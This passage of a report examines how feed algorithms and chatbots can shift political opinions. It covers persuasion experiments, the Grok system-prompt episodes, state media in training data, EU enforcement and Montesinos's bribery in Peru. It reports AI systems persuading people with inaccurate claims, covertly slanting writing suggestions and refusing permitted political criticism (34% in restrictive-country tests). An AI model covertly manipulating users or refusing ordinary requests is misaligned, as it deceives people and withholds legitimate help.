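None of this shows that Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, was steering the feed. An earlier study found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content long before he owned the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever held people's attention, which at that time happened to be conservative. On his reading, the experiment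 measured the side effect of a commercial design, and an owner who set out to change opinions might achieve more. There is a little evidence for this. Researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in X's feed, and this changed how users felt about the opposing party. X's own ranking had not done so in seven weeks.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

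The other three quarters of participants were using the algorithmic feed when the experiment began. Those who switched to the chronological feed ended with much the same opinions as those who did not.

This agrees with the best-known earlier experiment. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. Those users engaged less with the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that such findings had led to the provisional conclusion that feed algorithms had no measurable direct political effect.

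Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who follow an activist still see that activist's posts after they return to the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

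The Meta and X results can therefore both be right. The Meta researchers tested what happens when people who have used an algorithm for years lose it, and by then it may already have influenced whom they follow. They did not test the effect of first encountering the algorithm. The explanation also fits experiments in which people left Facebook and so lost the accounts they followed. Leaving reduced polarisation in 2018, and in 2020 it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

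Other explanations remain possible. Facebook and X had different owners, users and algorithms. People who had chosen the chronological feed on X were also older and better educated than the rest and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues could not adjust for personality. Someone who wants control over a feed may react differently to losing it.

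If this explanation is correct, the damage from a slanted ranking would be hard to repair. Even if a court ordered a company to stop slanting its ranking, users would still be following the accounts it had introduced them to.

### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer people's objections. Two large studies published on 4 December 2025 measured how much such conversations change opinions. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant of a position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

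The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's opinions by about 9 points. Among the leading models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was the most persuasive, with a shift of nearly 12 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36% to 42% of the original shift.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study was much larger, so its result on conversation deserves more weight. The two studies largely agree on tailoring. In the British study, giving the model information such as a person's age, party and reasons for their view added only about 0.4 points. The invented data-centre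 company might therefore have done almost as well with one good argument as with separate messages for the pensioner, the engineer and the environmentalist. But the models had only a few facts about each person, so this result may not apply to an assistant that someone has confided in for two years.

The researchers also tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

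Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but special training could matter more. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on thousands of earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result is evidence that persuasive AI could be available to more than just the largest companies, although the method does not help others reach as many people as those companies do.

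About 81% of the claims in these conversations were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model optimised for persuasion in every way they tested would shift people's opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

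The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both December studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation is that a model told to keep producing facts eventually runs short of good ones.

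### Persuasion about candidates

In a *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. They also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. A conversation of about six minutes with the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) note that this is about four times the effect of the average political advertisement in tests from the 2016 and 2020 elections.

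In Canada the shift was about ten points. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a few more facts may have affected them less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also reports that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which is close to the British result.

Here too, the chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence. The chatbots arguing for Trump were less accurate than those arguing for Harris, although the researchers had instructed all of them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" because models have more information about some subjects than others. An operator could therefore give both parties the same chatbot with the same instructions and still mislead one side's voters more than the other's.

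### AI against champion debaters

Any determined person might be able to shift someone's opinion by a few points in ten minutes of argument. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint, first posted June 2026). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

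The researchers gave the debaters generous conditions, letting them choose the ten policy questions, paying them for about eight hours of research and offering prizes of up to £1,000. The people the debaters tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

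| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems' average. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was within the margin of error.

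Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it was no more persuasive than the coached group. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate.

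People were poor judges of that accuracy, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up". So if an operator made its chatbot less truthful by training it to be persuasive, users might not notice.

The researchers also measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity, but they normally work face to face, and the study compared them with AI only in text.

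In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. These results reflect a single conversation. An operator could talk to the same person again the next day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

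### Influence that users do not notice

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them. An operator who wanted to change opinions quietly would not tell users, and a writing assistant is a good place to hide a slant because its users are focused on their writing.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University report two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an assistant set to favour one side offered to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had moved towards that side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

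That is about as large as the effect of an open argument with AI. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not realise that their opinions had changed. According to Scientific American, opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so reading a suggestion and rejecting it may be enough to change someone's opinion. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that researchers asked the 1,097 participants in the second experiment for their opinions weeks beforehand, and that a control group's opinions did not shift.

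The result also fits an earlier Cornell experiment, described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

A chatbot can have a slant even if nobody has told it to persuade. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered American voters divided 100 points between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, had five exchanges about politics with one of three leading models, and then divided the points again. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but on average the voters moved towards Biden, whom the models favoured. Of the chatbot experiments, this one most closely resembles a case where the slant comes from training data. However,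 every voter talked to one of the three models, so the study had no comparison group to show how far they would have moved after discussing politics with a neutral partner.

### Whether warnings help

The Cornell researchers warned people about the biased writing assistant, either before or after they wrote. "Nothing helped," Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

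Warnings seem to work better when they specify whom the AI is biased against. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that the model's training data was skewed towards the party they opposed.

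The strongest version of this warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by only 28%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 22% completely reversed their opinion after the warning, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. People who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer notice, which said that models can be biased and that companies try to correct this, offered less protection.

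ChatGPT was correcting mistakes in this experiment, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. Presumably it would also have made them more resistant to propaganda. A politician could use the same kind of warning to discredit a chatbot that gave honest answers about his record. Broad suspicion of AI would therefore reduce an operator's influence, but it would also make chatbots less useful for finding out what is true.

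Two studies of warnings, outside party politics and chatbot conversations, are more encouraging. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) showed people search results about an election in a biased order. Among 3,600 participants in 39 countries, voting preferences shifted by 39%, but an alert about the bias reduced the effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* also reports that warnings helped. It follows an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people did a simulated medical task with an AI system that made systematic mistakes, and kept making the same mistakes after they no longer had the system.

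Warnings may help most when people can identify the error themselves. The medical task had a right answer, which participants could find without AI. Someone writing about the death penalty has no right answer to check against, and after being warned that a suggestion might be biased, she may still not know what her opinion would have been without the suggestion. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

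### From points on a scale to votes

An average shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale can change more or less than 4% of votes, depending on how many people start near the middle. Suppose 0 means complete support for Trump and 100 means complete support for Harris. A voter who moves from 5 to 9 still votes for Trump, while one who moves from 48 to 52 may switch. In a polarised country with few people near the middle, an average shift of several points might change very few votes. People hold looser views on policy questions and cross the middle much more often. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of those who opposed a position at the start supported it after talking to AI.

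To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten million people vote in an election and 30% of them use a slanted feed or chatbot. If it causes 2% of those users to switch from candidate A to candidate B, A loses 60,000 votes, or 0.6% of the total, and B gains the same number. The margin therefore moves by 120,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. If A would otherwise have won by 50.5% to 49.5%, B now wins by 50.1% to 49.9%.

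The change in the margin is twice the share of voters exposed times the net share of those voters who switch (2 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points). It would fall to 0.6 points if another channel won back half of the switchers, or to 0.4 points if the slant stopped a month before the vote and two thirds of the switchers returned to A. An operator could therefore decide a close election with an effect that most researchers would call small, if it kept up its influence until voting day. The same effect would not change the result of an election that one side was winning by ten points.

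### What the experiments leave out

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, and nearly all the researchers paid their participants. This matters most for the chatbot studies, because few people would otherwise choose to spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. Participants in the British study could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average, so they must have found the conversations somewhat interesting. Getting people to start such a conversation is harder than keeping them talking, since few people use chatbots even for news.

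The conversations were also very short compared with the years people spend using a feed or an assistant. Longer exposure might have a larger effect if small shifts add up, or a smaller one if people learn to recognise a slant. The X experiment lasted seven weeks, longer than any of the chatbot conversations, but most of its participants had already been on the platform for far longer than that.

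In most of the chatbot experiments, people heard only one side. In a real campaign, the other side would answer, perhaps with an equally persuasive AI system, and the two effects might largely cancel out. The X experiment has less of this problem, because its participants kept watching television and talking to friends. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not remove the operator's advantage. If every campaign used the same few AI systems, the companies behind them could decide which positions the systems would argue for and how persuasively.

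Apart from the donations, the researchers measured only what people said, and people who say they have changed their minds may still vote as before. This could explain why these results look so different from the zero average effect that Kalla and Broockman found for campaigning. It may also be that most campaign messages never get several minutes of a voter's full attention.

The chatbot experiments also tested only the effect of arguments, not of hiding facts. No participant could report being influenced by a story that a chatbot had left out. The nearest evidence is the 58% drop in posts from news organisations on X, but that experiment cannot separate the effect of the missing news from that of the activists' posts that replaced it.

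### What a long-run study would need

To learn how far an operator could steer its users, researchers would need to start studying those users before the steering began, because people in the X experiment who had already used the algorithm kept their opinions after it was turned off. The best participants would be new users, or existing users whose opinions the researchers had recorded before the operator changed its feed or chatbot.

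They would also have to know when that change happened. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that outsiders know little about how companies configure their chatbots, how often they alter them and what the combined effects are. A platform can also change its algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone. A usable record of these changes would list every new system prompt, model and ranking rule with its date, and researchers would need to check it against answers and feeds they had collected themselves.

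Random assignment is harder to arrange, because an operator that secretly slanted the news for half its users during an election would be doing what the researchers wanted to warn about. Researchers could instead give a random group of users free access to a neutral alternative, or compare regions that received an update at different times. Assigning whole towns would be better than assigning individuals, because people discuss what they read. If a user of the slanted chatbot convinced her neighbour in the comparison group, the two groups would differ less and the study would underestimate the effect.

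The study would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in how people vote in a close race. The X experiment had about 600 in each group when it tested switching the algorithm on. Assigning whole towns to groups would require even more people, but it would let researchers use official results as well as surveys, because towns publish vote totals even though individual ballots are secret. The study should run through at least one election and continue after the slant ends, to measure any remaining effect.

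Studies should measure more than opinions and votes, because an operator can also do harm by keeping people ignorant or isolated. A survey of opinions alone would not show that a town had lost its common knowledge. Researchers should also ask whether participants know about events that the operator played down, and what they think their neighbours believe.

Finally, a study of deliberate steering could not leave the operator in charge of the data. The Meta researchers had the company's help, which led to questions about their independence. Gauthier and colleagues worked without such help, so they had a smaller sample and had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. Researchers studying deliberate steering would need the access that Meta gave without depending on the operator's goodwill, which would probably require a legal right to the data.

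## Who controls the main channels and what limits them

An operator that can shift opinions has little political power if few people rely on it, or if its users notice a slant and leave. Those who rank control of information above loss of control over AI therefore need to show that a few operators hold much of people's attention, and that these operators could misuse their position without anyone finding out in time.

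### Attention and votes

In *Media Power* (2018), the economist Andrea Prat defines a media organisation's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they would not make if reporting were unbiased. The simplest form of his measure divides each voter's attention equally among the sources she follows, so a source gets all the attention of a voter who follows nothing else and a quarter of the attention of one who follows four sources. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters, counting zero for those who never use it.

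Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 rely only on one chatbot, 40 use it with three other sources, and 40 do not use it. Its attention share is (20 + 40 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.30. The 20 people who rely only on the chatbot contribute 0.20 of that share, and the 40 who also use other sources contribute 0.10. If all 60 users had three other sources, the chatbot would still reach 60 people, but its share would be 0.15.

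*Where Do People Get Their News?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) gives an example with six sources, each of which reaches a third of the population and has half of its own market (television, newspapers or websites). One television channel's viewers follow no other source, so its attention share is 1/3. A website whose readers follow three sources has an attention share of only 1/9. The two would look equally powerful if judged by reach or market share.

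Kennedy and Prat use a simple model to convert attention shares into votes. Candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote against candidate A if all reporting were unbiased. The model assumes totally naive voters, who believe what they are told and do not respond to manipulation by looking for more sources. If an owner with attention share *a* publishes only what helps A, B loses that fraction of her support and ends up with (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can therefore defeat her if *s* is less than 1/(2(1 − *a*)), which makes *a*/(1 − *a*) the largest lead the owner can overturn.

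An owner with a share of 0.30 could overturn a lead for B of up to 43 percentage points (about 71% to 29%). With a share of 0.15, the limit is 18 points. Prat describes his index as an upper bound. Real voters have loyalties and doubts, and most of the shifts researchers have measured were far smaller. If only a quarter of voters were naive and the rest could not be swayed, the owner with a share of 0.30 could overturn a lead of about 8 points.

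Columbia Business School reports that in each of the 36 countries Kennedy and Prat studied, at least one media organisation had an attention share of 0.08 or more. If a quarter of voters are naive, an organisation with that share could overturn a 2-point lead, which would be enough to decide many elections. Media owners had this power before chatbots existed, so the newer question is whether AI-mediated communication gives more of it to fewer people.

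### How much attention the largest operators have

The shares in the table are approximate because the available figures for 2026 count different things. The feed shares come from the Reuters Institute's survey, and the search shares come from OpenAI's own comparison with Google and the lower outside estimate.

| Channel | What the figures count | Leading operators |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | News use of the four largest networks | Meta (Facebook and Instagram) 56%, Google (YouTube) 28%, TikTok 16% |
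| Search | Queries on Google and ChatGPT combined | Google 83–89%, OpenAI 11–17% |
| Chatbots | Users, according to the companies | ChatGPT 1.2 billion a week, Google's Gemini app 1 billion in all |

The European figures also show how quickly a chatbot can become a major search service. Cnam's *Summary of the formal proceedings launched within the DSA framework* lists 364 million monthly users in the European Union for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

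The survey allows a rough guess at chatbots' share of attention, which none of these numbers measures directly. Suppose the 1% of people who call AI their main source of news use nothing else, and the other 9% who get news from chatbots each week have three other sources. Chatbots together would have a share of about 0.03, well below that of the largest media organisation in any of the 36 countries. This guess leaves out search summaries, which reach many more people.

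Meta's attention share is probably larger. Prat's index adds up everything a company owns. The World Economic Forum (2014) gives the example of News Corp, which owned both Fox and the Wall Street Journal in 2012. If everyone who gets news from Facebook or Instagram had four sources in all, Meta's share would be (0.43 + 0.26) × 0.25, or about 0.17. However, a chatbot with the same share would be more powerful, because it could rewrite a newspaper's report in candidate A's favour as well as bury it, whereas Meta can only bury it.

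### What operators have changed, and who noticed

Grok, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI operates, has the best-documented record of political slants. It answers many questions publicly on X, where users can compare the replies.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Users who got Grok to reveal its instructions, within days |
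| May 2025 | After someone edited its system prompt, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | Users, the same day; xAI gave an explanation the next day |
| July 2025 | After new instructions and a software update, Grok made antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler | Users, within about a day; xAI apologised four days later |
| July 2025 | A new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's own posts before answering some controversial questions | Users, within days of its release |
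| November 2025 | Grok praised Musk extravagantly and ranked him above famous athletes | Users, within days |

xAI blamed the February and May changes on employees who had acted without permission. If that is true, one person could change what millions of people read without a colleague having to approve it. If it is false, the company misled the public about its own role. After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which made later edits easier to spot. Publication would not have revealed the Grok 4 problem, because xAI said the model had worked out for itself that it should find out what its maker thought.

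Users caught all of these interventions within days, but the list is biased towards clumsy ones because subtle ones are harder to detect. Users noticed the May edit to Grok because the chatbot brought up South African politics in replies about baseball. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, and made the answers slightly more sympathetic to one side, users might have taken months to see a pattern.

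Grokipedia is a different case because Musk announced what he was doing. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and on the first day readers pointed out that some were nearly identical to Wikipedia's. Anyone can compare the two encyclopedias and criticise the differences, but this becomes much harder once the articles are in a model's training data.

Political restrictions in Chinese models are deliberate and have a basis in law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users noticed that it could begin an answer about Tiananmen Square and then delete it, which suggests a filter on the finished text. The model also had restrictions from its training, but DeepSeek had published it for anyone to download, and within weeks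 the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer such questions. Outsiders have no such remedy for the latest Grok and ChatGPT models, which their developers have not published. Perplexity's version helped only people who knew about it and were free to use it.

### Pressure from governments

A government can influence a chatbot without help from its operator. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026, described in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, found text from China's state-coordinated media in AI training data and showed that such text can influence a model's answers. Such influence helps to explain the pro-government slant of answers in local languages, which the study examined across 37 countries.

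In a later audit, described on the political science site Good Authority, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's own language. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. This makes it more likely that the model learned the language from media under that country's government, which would be much less likely for Spanish, for example.

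LiFO's *Νέα μελέτη δείχνει ότι τα μεγάλα AI μοντέλα δυσκολεύονται να κριτικάρουν* reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expect governments to try. For now, the slant seems to be a side effect of ordinary censorship. This slant counts against the idea that only a few companies control what chatbots say, because an American company may pass on a foreign government's version of events without wanting to or knowing it.

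In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The board had asked ten commercial models, in English, for material such as pamphlets and limericks criticising political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such criticism and 14% of requests about more permissive ones. In an example from Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, Claude produced a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles but not one against Thailand's king or China's leader.

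The requests in this test came from a user in Australia, where Thai law does not apply. The board could not establish the cause, but suggested biases in the training data or companies' worries about liability. It also warned that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Models were also more likely to say that people should not protest against restrictive governments. A protester would have more trouble noticing this than a refusal, after which she can still write the pamphlet herself.

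The United States has put pressure on operators more directly. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, which the order calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. The order applies only to what the government buys, and it lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts, which could also help independent testers. But a company that wants federal contracts may not want to pay for a separate public model. If it sells the same model to both, the administration would help decide what counts as neutral when the public asks about the administration.

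Officials can also pressure a company informally, which Americans call jawboning. FIRE, a free-speech group, describes a letter in which Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, called a chatbot's unfavourable ranking of Trump's record on antisemitism "objectively" wrong. No lawsuit followed, but FIRE believes the threat of one put considerable pressure on the company. Jacob Mchangama, the director of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, points out that Google disabled consumer access to its Gemma model the day after a senator complained about it. The model had made up a serious accusation against the senator, so Google also had a good reason to act.

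Mchangama notes that AI companies' transparency reports do not include government requests for censorship, and wants companies to publish these requests in a shared database. In *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, his colleague Calvet-Bademunt (2026) draws on reports about 12 countries and regions and finds that governments often rely on existing rules, such as laws on national security or anti-state propaganda, rather than new AI laws. He thinks foreign governments may affect the answers Americans receive, because many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide. He cites a recent survey that found about one in five American voters had asked chatbots about elections and politics.

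### Users, testers and staff

Users can weaken an operator by using other sources as well. In the example with 100 people, suppose half of those who relied only on the chatbot began to use three other sources too. The chatbot's attention share would fall from 0.30 to (10 + 50 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.225, even though nobody stopped using it. But the people who give an operator most of its power are also the least likely to discover a slant, because they see no other account of events.

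Switching to a competitor does not always help either. Two chatbots may have been trained on the same state media, and the personal context that Sanders and Schneier describe gives people a reason to stay with the one they use. Someone who leaves Facebook also loses access to her friends' posts there. Regulators can help competitors offer a real alternative. Search Engine Journal reports that a binding EU decision of July 2026 requires Google to share search data with rivals, and that chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive it.

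Outside testers are better placed than users to find a mild slant, because they can ask many models the same questions and compare the answers statistically. As the Oversight Board's study shows, the method's main weakness is that testers see a pattern without learning who or what caused it. Testers may also miss a slant that depends on what an assistant has stored about a particular person, because a new test account has no history.

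Employees may know the cause, and sometimes they talk to the press or their documents leak. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The documents became public in February 2026, after people had used Grok to undress children in photographs, so the leak helped explain the harm but came too late to prevent it. A team that small also has few people who might object to an instruction or report it.

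### What European law requires

American law both limits and protects operators. FIRE wants the courts to treat AI output as constitutionally protected speech, which would help a company resist an official like Bailey. That protection would also make it harder for a legislature to forbid the company from slanting its answers.

The EU has gone further with its Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They must assess and reduce risks that include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", in the words of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). The law itself, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires them to assess these risks at least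 once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The law explicitly covers risks from a service's algorithms.

Large services must also pay for a yearly outside audit, give approved researchers access to data and offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Fines for breaches can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. These rules would help researchers detect a political slant, but they do not require a feed or chatbot to be politically neutral.

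The law's effectiveness depends heavily on how honestly companies assess themselves. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, even though X had built it into the platform. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok users generated and shared at least 23,000 such images on X. The Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026, and Vergnolle asks what the law can achieve against disinformation if it fails against content that is so clearly illegal.

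An operator that slanted its own service would have even less reason to describe the risk accurately. Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society organisations, therefore usefully ask whether platforms' risk reports treat harm to public debate as a result of the platform's own structure or only of misuse by others. A company can write at length about foreign bots without discussing how its owner might use the ranking system.

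On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot to come under the stricter rules. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties apply to its search function, which only a portion of ChatGPT's users use, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The rules might therefore cover a slanted answer when ChatGPT searches the web but not when it answers the same question from its training data. The Commission will have to settle how far the duties reach as it supervises ChatGPT.

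### What regulators have enforced

By the beginning of December 2026, the Commission had reached 20 preliminary findings that companies had broken the DSA but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). None of these fines punished a platform for slanting political information, since AliExpress and Temu are online shops and X was fined over transparency. X later gave way on transparency and proposed remedies, which the EU accepted in July 2026, about seven months after the fine, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports.

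Cases about elections have moved more slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its alleged failure to limit interference in Romania's presidential election. The spokesperson quoted in Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* said the aim was to ensure that no technology executive had intervened out of personal preference. Two years later, the Commission had fined other companies but not TikTok.

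Meta made binding commitments on illegal content and appeals on 30 November 2026. For example, users will reach the tool for reporting illegal posts in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The investigations into disinformation, the visibility of political content and tools for monitoring elections continue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

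The Commission defends its caution by saying that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. That is reasonable for a single case, but elections take place on fixed dates, and an operator could influence several before a careful investigation ended. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews the recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and calls the results sobering.

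The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning manipulation itself. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also classifies systems intended to influence elections or votes as high-risk, though the duties for that category do not apply yet. No regulator appears to have used the prohibition against a chatbot operator over a political slant. A regulator would have to show that the slant seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Researchers find such effects difficult to measure even when they choose the slant themselves.

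## Whether captured information has broken institutions before

The experiments on feeds and chatbots measure only opinions and small donations. None of them tracks whether a change of opinion affects a court, a parliament or an election commission, so they can't show whether control of information makes institutions fail. Rulers have taken over newspapers, radio and television many times, and these cases offer some evidence. The best-documented is Peru in the 1990s, because the man who bought the television channels kept the receipts.

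### What Montesinos paid

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990 and put the intelligence service under Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer who had worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. Peru had elections, opposition parties, safeguards for its judges and a free press. Montesinos bribed people in all of these institutions, filmed the meetings and made many recipients sign for the money. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used the receipts, tapes and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

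| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | How many he needed | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | Three of the five on the Supreme Court, and a friendly judge for each sensitive case | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Ten more votes in a Congress of 120 | Under $300,000 |
| Television owners | $500,000–1.5 million for the three largest channels | Every widely watched channel | Over $3 million |

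The total for judges is partly a guess because the amounts for 26 of them are missing. Even so, television cost more than five times as much as the judges and politicians combined.

Channel 2 gave Montesinos full control of its news for $500,000 a month. He could review each day's programmes before they aired, and the channel could not mention candidates for president or Congress without his written approval. He boasted of meeting the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article. No court would have enforced these deals, so Montesinos paid monthly to give people a reason to keep cooperating. He could also threaten to ruin anyone who turned against him by releasing the tapes, though this would have ruined him too.

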